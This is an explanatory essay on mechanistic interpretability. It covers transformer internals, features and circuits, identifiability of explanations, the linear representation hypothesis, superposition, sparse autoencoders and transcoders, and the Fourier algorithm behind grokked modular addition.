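# Mechanistic interpretability: its methods, its foundations and whether its questions have determinate answers

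## What does mechanistic interpretability ask, and what is a determinate answer?

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by finding the internal parts and steps that produce its behaviour. It is needed because developers choose an architecture and a training procedure, but training sets the network's numbers, often billions of them, through repeated small adjustments. Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that people specify how a model learns without specifying what it learns.

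Researchers have been interested in what networks learn since at least the 1980s. The present programme took shape in 2020, when Olah, Cammarata and colleagues traced small algorithms through the weights of an image classifier in *Zoom In*. The following year, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues began the same kind of work on transformers, the architecture behind large language models, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The term "mechanistic interpretability" has since spread, and *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four uses of it, from a narrow one that requires a causal claim to loose ones that cover any study of a model's internals. The causal sense is the one that matters for whether the field's questions have correct answers.

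### A transformer in outline

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. It first replaces each input token with a vector, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Each layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back in. The final vector is therefore the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers have added. A last matrix turns that sum into scores.

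Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one position to another. For the token at position *i*, a head computes a share A<sub>ij</sub> for each position *j* up to and including *i*, and the shares add up to one. The head then adds this to the residual stream at position *i*:

W<sub>O</sub> · Σ<sub>j</sub> A<sub>ij</sub> W<sub>V</sub> x<sub>j</sub>

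Here x<sub>j</sub> is the residual stream at position *j*, and W<sub>V</sub> and W<sub>O</sub> are matrices fixed during training. The shares determine where the information comes from, and the matrices determine what the head copies. Elhage and colleagues showed that one can study the two separately.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries of the residual stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function; one common choice replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is the neuron's activation. Each neuron also has a fixed vector, which the layer multiplies by the activation before adding the result to the stream.

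Weights are the entries of all these matrices, and they stay fixed once training is over. Activations are the values that the network computes for each input. In the simplest case, we can read the mechanism from the weights alone. A transformer with no layers has only the first and last matrices, so its scores depend only on the current token. The best it can do is match how often one token follows another in text, for instance "Obama" after "Barack". Larger models still contain this direct path, and their layers add to its output.

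### Features and circuits

Networks would be easier to interpret if every neuron had one meaning, and some neurons come close. In InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, Olah and colleagues studied a family of neurons that respond to curved edges, each in its own orientation. As they rotated an image that strongly activated one of these neurons, that neuron's activation fell and the activation of the neuron for the next orientation rose. They also made a replacement for these neurons, setting its weights by hand according to their account of how the neurons worked, and it behaved much like the original.

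Another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Neurons like this one are called polysemantic, and they are why Olah and colleagues defined a feature as a direction in a layer's activation space. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and a single neuron is the simplest case. Directions can also overlap, which would let a layer hold more features than it has dimensions. Researchers call this superposition, and they train sparse autoencoders to separate the overlapping directions.

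Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that "feature" sometimes means a direction inside the network and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. It is clearer to use the word only for the property and to say that the direction encodes it.

A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation that researchers propose is responsible for a behaviour. For example, in InceptionV1, detectors for wheels and windows feed a detector for cars. Olah and colleagues drew their circuits with features as nodes and weights as edges. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses neurons as nodes and requires only that some path lead from an input to an output. Searches under these two definitions can return different circuits.

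### The questions, and the levels at which one can answer them

When a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", researchers can ask what it represents in the process, perhaps the country or the fact that a city's name has to follow. They can also ask where it represents this, meaning in which layer, at which token and along which direction, and what algorithm it uses to get from a country to its capital. If swapping "France" for "Italy" changes the output to "Rome", they can ask which internal differences caused the change.

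An answer to one of these questions is rarely an answer to another. A layer may hold the country's name in readable form even if nothing later in the network uses it, so knowing what the layer represents isn't enough to identify the algorithm. Tracing the change from Paris to Rome explains one pair of prompts, whereas an algorithm should cover every country. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) use roughly this difference to distinguish the field from an earlier strand of interpretability research. Researchers in that strand asked why a model made a particular decision, while mechanistic researchers ask how the model solves a general class of problems. Méloux and colleagues require a complete explanation to supply both an algorithm and its location in the network.

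An algorithm is only one level at which to describe a machine. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels, the task, the algorithm and the implementation, and used a cash register as one of his examples. The register's task is addition, which we can work out from what shopping requires. For example, the order in which the cashier rings up the goods must not change the bill. Its algorithm might be the schoolbook one, which starts from the right-hand column and carries whenever a sum passes nine, or it might be addition in binary. Its implementation might be metal wheels or transistors, though a child with a pencil can also carry out the schoolbook algorithm. The levels constrain each other only loosely, so knowing that the register adds is not enough to work out its algorithm or its implementation.

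Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply the scheme to language models, with next-token prediction as the task and neurons and circuits as the implementation. In one of their examples, the task alone suggests an explanation for a model's errors, without any examination of the network. GPT-4, now an old model, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. The likely reason is that "30" is more common in text, and training to predict text favours common continuations.

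Some disagreements turn out to be about levels of abstraction. Researchers had reached different conclusions about whether small networks all learn the same method for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the confusion to comparisons that mixed these levels. The circuits differ between networks, but the networks share a more abstract procedure.

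### Why the questions seem to have answers

Researchers can record every activation in a neural network, overwrite any of them and run the rest of the computation again. The weights are stored in a file, and for a fixed input the network computes the same scores every time, up to rounding. Randomness comes in only afterwards, if a program uses the scores to draw the next token at random. A neuroscientist cannot record every cell of a living human brain, or rerun the same moment with one cell changed. Sharkey and colleagues describe researchers' access to neural networks, and control over them, as greater than biology allows.

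*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) formalizes this by describing a network and a distribution of inputs as a structural causal model. Such a model is a system of variables, each a function of others, in which any variable can be forced to a new value to see what would follow. For example, we can ask what the scores would be if a certain neuron in layer 9 had the value 3 on a given prompt. This question has exactly one answer, which a computer can find by running the network once with the neuron set to 3.

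The effect of changing one neuron is a number that the network produces. An algorithm is a shorter description of many such numbers, and somebody has to decide what the description may leave out. Much of the field has still expected the question "Which algorithm does the network run?" to have an equally determinate answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes to mechanistic interpretability a kind of scientific realism that aims at the one true algorithm, and Méloux and colleagues find the assumption of a single explanation implicit in the field's practice.

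Elhage and colleagues compare their work to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. The comparison is good but less reassuring than it looks, because different source texts can compile to the same binary. Even perfect knowledge of the binary therefore doesn't identify which text the programmer wrote, and nobody wrote a source text for a trained network.

### Identifiability

Statisticians have a precise term for the situation in which data can single out an answer. A model is identifiable if different values of its parameters always predict different data, so that with enough data one could recover the true values. The bias of a coin is identifiable, since enough tosses reveal it. The simplest failure fits in two lines:

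y = a · b · x

a = 2, b = 3 gives y = 6x, and so does a = 1, b = 6.

Someone who sees only pairs of *x* and *y* can learn that the product *ab* is 6 but cannot learn *a* or *b*. More data will not help, and neither will a better fitting procedure, because identifiability is a property of the model, not of the estimation method, as *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) stresses. The same problem arises in less artificial models, such as the one in *Observational nonidentifiability, generalized likelihood and free energy* (2020), where an observer sees a hidden yes-or-no signal only through noise. Even infinitely many observations determine only the product of two quantities, one belonging to the signal and one to the noise.

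All the pairs (*a*, *b*) whose product is 6 form an equivalence class, a set of explanations that fit the available evidence equally well. A determinate answer can be a single explanation or a single class of equivalent ones, and this class is enough to predict *y*. It is not enough when its members differ in something that matters to the person asking. For example, it includes both *a* = 2, *b* = 3 and *a* = −2, *b* = −3, so it does not determine the sign of *a*.

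An assumption can shrink the class. If we assume that *a* and *b* are equal and positive, both must be √6. New evidence can shrink it too. The equation describes a tiny network with one hidden neuron, whose activation is *bx* and whose output weight is *a*. If we feed in *x* = 1 and measure an activation of 3, then *b* is 3 and *a* is 2. Looking inside networks is appealing largely because internal measurements can narrow the possible answers in this way.

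Méloux and colleagues extended the concept from parameters to explanations, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets fixed standards of validity. They count two explanations as conflicting only if both cover the same behaviour and simplify it in the same way, but give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. In the one-neuron network, "it multiplies by six" and "it triples and then doubles" do not conflict, because the first describes the task and the second describes the steps.

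### Four ways an answer can fail

An answer can simply be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test on BERT, an early language model, with random weights in place of the trained ones. A simple classifier, trained on BERT's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews, could still predict to some degree whether a sentence was positive or negative. Anyone who concluded that this network computes sentiment would be mistaken. Careful controls catch mistakes of this kind, but they can miss the failures that bear on determinacy.

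Some questions in mechanistic interpretability may have no determinate answer. Suppose a network contains two separate pathways, both active, and each enough to produce the output alone. This is plausible, since researchers sometimes remove a component and find the behaviour unchanged because other components compensate. A researcher who knew every number in the network might still be unable to say which pathway produced the output, because each is sufficient, neither is necessary, and it is hard to see what else there would be to discover. Williams and colleagues take a similar view of a much broader question, how to divide a complex system into parts. They reject the assumption that there is one natural division, whatever one wants to explain about the system.

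A question may also have a true answer that the evidence doesn't single out. This was the case for the values of *a* and *b* until somebody read the neuron. Whether several answers remain depends on the kind of evidence, so richer experiments may settle the question. Tests of inputs and outputs alone will never settle which algorithm a network runs, because many algorithms compute the same function. This is a large part of the case for intervening on the internals. If several algorithms still fit the evidence after every possible intervention, it is hard to say how this differs from there being no fact about which one the network runs. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination.

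A question may also have a unique answer that takes too much computation to find. One example is the smallest number of connections that reproduces a network's outputs on a given set of inputs. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output has 18 connections, so there are 2<sup>18</sup> = 262,144 ways to choose which to keep, and a computer can try them all. With 100 connections there are about 10<sup>30</sup> ways, and language models have billions of weights. A clever search might avoid most of that work, but Méloux and colleagues point to results on the computational hardness of such queries as a sign that the field may face fundamental limits.

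The question may also have been too vague to have an answer. "What is the circuit for French grammar?" leaves open which sentences count, how closely the circuit must match the whole network, and what values to give the parts outside it. Many of the field's questions start out this vague, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that anyone offering an explanation should first declare which causal questions it has to answer, how much weight each question gets, what form the explanation may take, and how to measure its errors. This resolves some puzzles. For the two redundant pathways, the answer to "Which one, if removed alone, changes the output?" is neither, so part of what looked like a missing fact was an ambiguity in the word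 "produced". The question about French grammar is less likely to be resolved so easily, because two different circuits can meet the declared standard equally well.

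## How does linear algebra describe what a network represents?

A transformer mostly adds vectors and multiplies them by matrices, so researchers also use vectors to describe what it represents. They usually assign each feature a direction in activation space. Whether a network has one correct set of such directions depends a good deal on where its nonlinear steps are.

### The residual stream and attention heads

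Written out, the final vector of the residual stream is

x<sub>final</sub> = x<sub>0</sub> + o<sub>1</sub> + o<sub>2</sub> + … + o<sub>n</sub>

Here x<sub>0</sub> is the token's initial vector, and each *o* is the output of one attention head or MLP layer. If we ignore a normalization step just before it, the last matrix multiplies each term separately, so the score for "Paris" is also a sum. Researchers can therefore calculate how much each component directly added to the score. Information stays in the stream until another component cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw signs that some neurons and heads do this by reading a vector and adding its negative.

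Besides W<sub>V</sub> and W<sub>O</sub>, an attention head has two matrices, W<sub>Q</sub> and W<sub>K</sub>, which determine the shares A<sub>ij</sub>. W<sub>Q</sub> turns the stream at position *i* into a short vector called a query, and W<sub>K</sub> turns the stream at position *j* into a key. Up to a constant, their dot product is the score

s<sub>ij</sub> = (W<sub>Q</sub>x<sub>i</sub>) · (W<sub>K</sub>x<sub>j</sub>) = x<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup> (W<sub>Q</sub><sup>T</sup>W<sub>K</sub>) x<sub>j</sub>

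and a function called softmax turns the scores into the shares. Only the product W<sub>Q</sub><sup>T</sup>W<sub>K</sub>, the QK matrix, affects where the head looks. Only W<sub>O</sub>W<sub>V</sub>, the OV matrix, affects what it copies from there.

Both products are large square matrices, but their rank is low because queries, keys and values often have just 64 or 128 entries. In a model with a 4,096-dimensional stream, at least 3,968 independent directions have no effect on what a head with 128-dimensional values copies. Heads can therefore share the stream with little interference by writing to different subspaces.

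In small models with a single attention layer and no MLPs, Elhage and colleagues multiplied these matrices by the first and last matrices of the network to get readable tables of tokens. Ten of the twelve heads in one model mostly copied, meaning they raised the score of the token they attended to. The tables also explained some errors. If one head raises the score of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the score of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK matrix makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the OV matrix then raises the scores of "mind" and "bay" whether the current word is "in" or "at".

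### Freedom of basis

Suppose that a matrix *A* writes a vector and a matrix *B* reads it, with nothing nonlinear in between. For any invertible matrix *R*,

y = BAx = (BR<sup>−1</sup>)(RA)x

Replacing the weights *A* and *B* with *RA* and *BR*<sup>−1</sup> changes the intermediate vector from *Ax* to *RAx* but leaves the output the same on every input. The one-neuron network had the same ambiguity, since its outputs determined the product *ab* but neither factor. We can measure the activations to learn which of the equivalent networks we have. But a statement that is true of one and false of another is about the choice of coordinates, and Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that it should not count as a statement about the model.

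An attention head's queries and keys can be changed without changing the function the network computes. For any invertible matrix Λ, replacing W<sub>Q</sub> with ΛW<sub>Q</sub> and W<sub>K</sub> with (Λ<sup>T</sup>)<sup>−1</sup>W<sub>K</sub> leaves the QK matrix unchanged. A suitable Λ can make the angle between two different queries almost anything, so that angle gives no information about the function. Rotary position encoding, which many current models use, restricts the choice of Λ but still leaves some freedom.

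We can similarly rotate the residual stream, and every matrix that reads or writes it, without changing the model's behaviour. (Many transformers rescale the stream to a standard length before each layer, which rules out most changes other than rotations.) So we have no reason to expect the stream's 17th coordinate to mean anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a basis privileged if the architecture makes its axes special, and the stream has no such basis.

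An elementwise nonlinearity creates one. The function that replaces negative numbers with zero is called ReLU. If a ReLU stands between the two matrices, inserting *R* before it and *R*<sup>−1</sup> after it is harmless only if

ReLU(Rz) = R · ReLU(z) for every vector z

This rules out negative entries in *R*. If an entry is −1, the input that is 1 in the matching coordinate and 0 elsewhere gives 0 on the left and −1 on the right. It also rules out two positive entries in one row. For the row (1, 1) and the input (1, −1), the left side is ReLU(0) = 0 and the right side is 1 + 0 = 1. Entries of other sizes fail in the same way. Because *R* is invertible, each row therefore has exactly one nonzero entry, which is positive, and no two rows have theirs in the same column. So *R* can only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number, for example by doubling a neuron's incoming weights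 and halving its outgoing ones.

So a neuron in an MLP layer is a well-defined unit, unlike a coordinate of the residual stream. It may still have several meanings, like the neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts.

### The linear representation hypothesis

If the coordinates of the stream have no meaning of their own, we have to look for directions that do. According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation vector *h* has the form

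h = b + x<sub>1</sub>w<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>w<sub>2</sub> + … + x<sub>n</sub>w<sub>n</sub>

where w<sub>i</sub> is the direction for feature *i*, x<sub>i</sub> is how strongly the feature is present, and *b* is a constant vector. The features themselves can be complicated functions of the text. Only the step from features to activations has to be linear. One argument for the hypothesis is that a neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step.

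*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features have linear directions, from a weak one, that some do. The strong version has known counterexamples, and the weak version is a poor hypothesis because it is nearly impossible to refute. It concludes that a claim of linearity is testable only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset.

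Whether a linear classifier can read a property from a network's activations can depend on how the property is defined. Researchers trained a network on the moves of the board game Othello, then trained linear classifiers to read the board from its activations. The classifiers got only 62–75% of squares right when stones were labelled black or white, but 99% when stones were labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A stone's colour depends on whether it belongs to the player about to move and on which colour that player has, and no weighted sum of those two facts gives the stone's colour. Anyone who had tried only the black and white labels might have concluded that the network stored the board nonlinearly.

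Results also vary with the training data. Lee and colleagues cite a study of two language models that found linear representations for pairs that often occur together in text, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer pairs such as companies and their chief executives.

### Probes, differences of means and steering

Several simple tools rest on the hypothesis. A linear probe is a classifier that computes *w · h + b* from an activation *h*, with *w* and *b* trained on labelled examples. A difference of means needs no training. It is the average activation on texts that have a feature minus the average on texts that lack it. Steering adds a multiple of a vector to the activation, giving *h + αv*, before the rest of the network runs. If a probe succeeds, that is evidence that the activation contains the information in readable form, whereas successful steering is evidence that changing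 the activation changes the network's behaviour.

Probe weights and steering vectors are lists of numbers of the same length, but Yao and colleagues show that treating them as the same direction requires an extra assumption. If we change coordinates by *h′ = Ah*, a steering vector *v* becomes *Av*, but a probe *w* has to become (A<sup>T</sup>)<sup>−1</sup>*w* to give the same readout. Suppose both are (1, 1), and *A* doubles the first coordinate. The steering vector becomes (2, 1) and the probe (½, 1). Both work as before, but they now point in different directions. They would have stayed equal under a rotation, which preserves lengths and angles, so comparing them makes sense only if there is a reason to treat the original lengths and angles as the right ones.

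One example from Yao and colleagues is a study of how chat models refuse requests. The researchers computed a single difference of means. They added it to activations, where its length matters, and removed the component along it, where only the line it lies on matters. Both interventions worked, and the researchers reported them as evidence for one refusal direction. Yao and colleagues don't call that wrong, and I wouldn't either, but the two results support slightly different claims.

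### The Jacobian lens

A lens turns an intermediate activation into a ranked list of tokens. The oldest kind, the logit lens, multiplies the activation by the matrix that normally comes at the end of the network. This assumes that an intermediate layer uses the same coordinates as the last one. The assumption is poor in early layers, and on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT, the method fails altogether, according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026). The tuned lens uses a correction for each layer, trained to match the model's final output. It tends to show the final answer early and miss the intermediate steps.

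Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a correction based on cause and effect. A Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which a function's outputs change when its inputs change slightly. For each layer ℓ they computed

J<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂h<sub>final,t′</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ,t</sub>

over a thousand prompts, all positions *t*, and all positions *t′* from *t* onwards. Reading an activation means multiplying it by J<sub>ℓ</sub>, normalizing, and applying the last matrix. With the identity matrix in place of J<sub>ℓ</sub>, the method becomes the logit lens.

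In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens gave "nine" in the middle of the network and "seven" some layers later, though neither word was in the output. The lens also supplies one direction per token, which can serve as a probe or a steering vector. When the model had silently chosen a sport, replacing the component along the "soccer" direction with one along the "rugby" direction made it answer "Rugby".

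The researchers then split their vectors for concepts into a part built from a few lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped. A method that looks for directions of large variance, such as principal component analysis, could easily miss such a part.

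Averaging has a cost, which Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out. An average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it. Imagine a direction that pushes the model towards "yes" in half of all contexts and equally strongly towards "no" in the rest. It matters in every context and vanishes from the average. For a direction *v* of length one, they show that

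‖J<sub>ℓ</sub>v‖ = a(v) · ρ<sub>τ</sub>(v) · ρ<sub>c</sub>(v)

where *a* is the average size of the direction's effect, and the other two factors, each between 0 and 1, measure how consistent the effect is across later token positions and across contexts. The lens is thus biased towards slow, general features such as the topic of a document. It also handles only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and Barez and colleagues add that in Sonnet 4.5 it is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the network's depth.

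Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, revise the method. They sort the activations into clusters, fit a Jacobian to each, and combine the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. This version was better at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

### Days of the week

A feature may need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order, within a plane of activation space. The months also form a circle. The paper calls a two-dimensional feature irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into two features that are statistically independent or that never occur together. A feature made up of latitude and longitude would be reducible if the two varied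 independently. The coordinates of a point on a circle are not independent, because knowing one narrows the other to two values.

They tested whether models use the circle on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They then replaced the part of the activation in the plane of the circle with the point for another day and set the rest to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer did. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of 49 correctly, about what guessing would give, so a model that has a representation can't necessarily use it for a task.

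It is less clear whether the points between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues saw "very early on Monday" shift towards Sunday and "very late" towards Tuesday, which suggested a continuous representation of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but they were at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Steering halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push outside the plane changed it by one to two hours. When the model was uncertain between two days, its activations moved towards the centre of the circle along the line for one of the days, rather than into the gap between them.

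Seven states on a circle therefore describe the data better than a continuous ring. Days are discrete, though, and a continuous feature such as colour might behave differently. Both versions are consistent with a looser form of the hypothesis, in which activations are sums of points from low-dimensional subspaces. Some representations seem harder to fit into this form. Lee and colleagues' examples include a recurrent network, an older kind of language model, that stores token positions in concentric layers like an onion.

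### Superposition in two dimensions

A layer with two dimensions has room for only two perpendicular directions. It can store three features if the directions overlap, for example at 120 degrees to each other:

w<sub>1</sub> = (1, 0), w<sub>2</sub> = (−½, √3/2), w<sub>3</sub> = (−½, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two directions is −0.5. If only the first feature is present, the code is (1, 0, 0) and the activation is w<sub>1</sub>. Taking the dot product with each direction gives the readouts (1, −0.5, −0.5). The two negative numbers are interference, and ReLU sets them to zero, which recovers the code exactly. If the first two features are present, the readouts are (0.5, 0.5, −1), and ReLU gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has the right features at half their strength.

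How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then only about 1% of the inputs that contain any of them contain more than one. If each is present in half of inputs, the figure is 57%.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks of this kind, with the output ReLU(W<sup>T</sup>Wx + b), to squeeze features into fewer dimensions and recover them. They gave five features of unequal importance two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring unit directions in a pentagon have a dot product of about 0.31, and ReLU alone doesn't remove the resulting interference. A negative *b* removes it but also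 lowers the true feature's output, which slightly longer directions offset. A version without the ReLU never used superposition, because negative interference then increases the loss as much as positive interference does.

The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space can grow exponentially with its dimension. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) derives an exponential capacity even when a linear readout has to recover the features. These results establish how many features a layer could store, but how many a trained language model does store this way is an empirical question.

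Superposition also makes it ambiguous which features are present. The three directions in the example sum to zero, so adding the same amount to every feature leaves the activation unchanged. The codes (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) both give

w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> = 2w<sub>1</sub> + 2w<sub>2</sub> + w<sub>3</sub> = (½, √3/2)

and so does (1 + *t*, 1 + *t*, *t*) for every *t*. No measurement of the activation can choose between them. If we require that codes have no negative entries and prefer the one with the fewest active features, we get (1, 1, 0). Without the first requirement, (0, 0, −1) would be sparser still. The preference can also be mistaken: if all three features really are present at strength 1, the activation is zero, and the sparsest code is that nothing is there.

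The Jacobian lens has the same problem, since there are more tokens than dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues solve it the same way, using nonnegative combinations of usually no more than 25 lens directions.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

In the triangle we knew the directions. In a language model they have to come from the data, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool for finding them. It is a small network with one hidden layer that takes an activation *h* and tries to rebuild it:

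f = ReLU(Eh + c)

ĥ = Df + b

The vector *f* is the code. It has many more entries than *h*, and each column of the matrix *D* is the direction for one entry. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *c* and *b* to minimize, on average over many activations,

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub> + … + f<sub>m</sub>)

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors and the second penalizes large codes. Ideally the second term would count the active entries, but a count changes in jumps, so training by small adjustments needs a smooth substitute. The sum also requires a limit on the length of *D*'s columns, because otherwise the SAE could halve every entry of *f* and double every column, which would lower the penalty without making the code sparser.

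In the triangle, both (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) rebuild the activation perfectly, but their penalties are 2λ and 5λ, so the first has the lower loss. The penalty also makes the SAE systematically underestimate feature strengths. For a single feature of strength 1, the loss is (1 − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is lowest at *f* = 1 − λ/2, or 0.95 when λ is 0.1. The penalty may also lead the SAE to learn directions that mix features. Since w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> has length 1, a fourth column for "features 1 and 2 together" would represent that case at a penalty of λ instead of 2λ.

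The sparsity penalty removes most of the freedom in choosing a basis. Without it, we could mix the entries of *f* with any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in *D*. Yao and colleagues point out that a sparsity penalty leaves only reordering and sign changes, and the ReLU rules out sign changes. This argument covers only codes that are linear mixtures of each other, so it does not settle whether two SAEs trained on the same activations will find the same features.

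An SAE direction may also be only part of a feature. An SAE tends to represent a circular feature with many similar directions, because using just two would keep both active all the time. Engels and colleagues found their circles by clustering similar SAE directions and reconstructing the activations from one cluster at a time.

The features an SAE finds depend on which activations it is trained to reconstruct. The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes SAEs trained on the average activation over a whole turn of a conversation instead of the activations at single tokens. In one turn, a chat model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the averaged one concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model used as a judge chose the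 averaged features as the better description in 77% of cases, but they were worse at picking out a particular turn from ten (74%, against 95% for the ordinary features).

A transcoder has nearly the same equations and a different target. It takes the input *x* of an MLP layer and tries to predict that layer's output:

‖MLP(x) − (Df + b)‖² + λ(f<sub>1</sub> + … + f<sub>m</sub>), where f = ReLU(Ex + c)

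An SAE describes the vector at one point in the network, and a transcoder approximates how an MLP layer turns its input vector into its output vector. Researchers can therefore replace the MLP layer with the transcoder and trace through the weights how its features affect later features. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to the outputs of several later MLP layers.

The inputs that activate a feature do not reliably show what the feature does. In the May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two cross-layer transcoder features that were both active on the word "green" when a model had to name the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", and suppressing the other changed nothing. The second feature connected mostly to later features for hexadecimal colour codes. When the team asked for the code for green instead,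 suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

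## How is an algorithm recovered from weights and activations?

Knowing what one feature does to one answer is far from knowing the algorithm. Researchers have come closest to recovering an algorithm in small networks trained on arithmetic, where a computer can check an explanation against all possible inputs. They have so far produced only partial accounts of how production language models process single prompts.

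### Modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 112 + 3 gives 2. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorized these but did not get the other pairs right until around the 10,000th pass through the data. Researchers call this delay grokking.

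The first clue was in the embedding matrix, which gives each number from 0 to 112 a vector with 128 coordinates. Each coordinate therefore has 113 values, one for each number, and a Fourier transform rewrites this list of values as a sum of waves with up to 56 different frequencies. An unstructured list would need nearly all of them. Nanda and colleagues added up the strength of each frequency over the 128 coordinates and found that only six stood out. The rest of the network made significant use of five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Rotating the residual stream would leave the totals unchanged, so the finding does not depend on a choice of basis.

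A wave of frequency *k* places the numbers on a circle. If *w* = 2π*k*/113, the number *a* sits at the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), and adding two numbers means adding their angles. The network can do this by multiplying coordinates:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives each candidate answer *c* the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

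which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct sum. The cosines and sines of *wc* are constants, so a matrix can carry out this last step.

An ordinary clock face works the same way with 12 in place of 113. For *k* = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. To add 10 and 3, start from their points, (0.5, −0.866) and (0, 1). The identities give

0.5 · 0 − (−0.866) · 1 = 0.866

(−0.866) · 0 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.5

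and (0.866, 0.5) is the point at 30 degrees, or one o'clock. The score is 1 for one o'clock, 0.866 for its neighbours 12 and 2, and −1 for 7 on the opposite side.

The lead over the neighbours is small, and with 113 numbers it almost vanishes. Because 113 is prime, there is a wrong answer with a score of 0.998 whichever single frequency the network uses. Several frequencies together solve the problem. On the clock face, a second wave with *k* = 5 gives 12 and 2 a score of −0.866, so in the sum of the two waves they get 0 while the correct answer gets 2. The best wrong answers are now 3 and 11, with a score of 1. The formula for the transformer's logits, its scores for the possible answers, is likewise a sum over the five frequencies:

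logit(c) ≈ Σ<sub>k</sub> α<sub>k</sub> cos(w<sub>k</sub>(a + b − c))

With five fitted coefficients α<sub>k</sub>, it accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits.

Many procedures could produce such logits, so Nanda and colleagues also looked for the intermediate steps. The matrix that leads from the 512 neurons to the logits turned out to read almost nothing except ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. They then measured what the neurons supply along each direction. For the cosine of frequency 14, the two largest terms were

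44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb)

The two coefficients came out equal in size and opposite in sign, as the identity requires, though the measurement did not force them to. Ablations also supported this interpretation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

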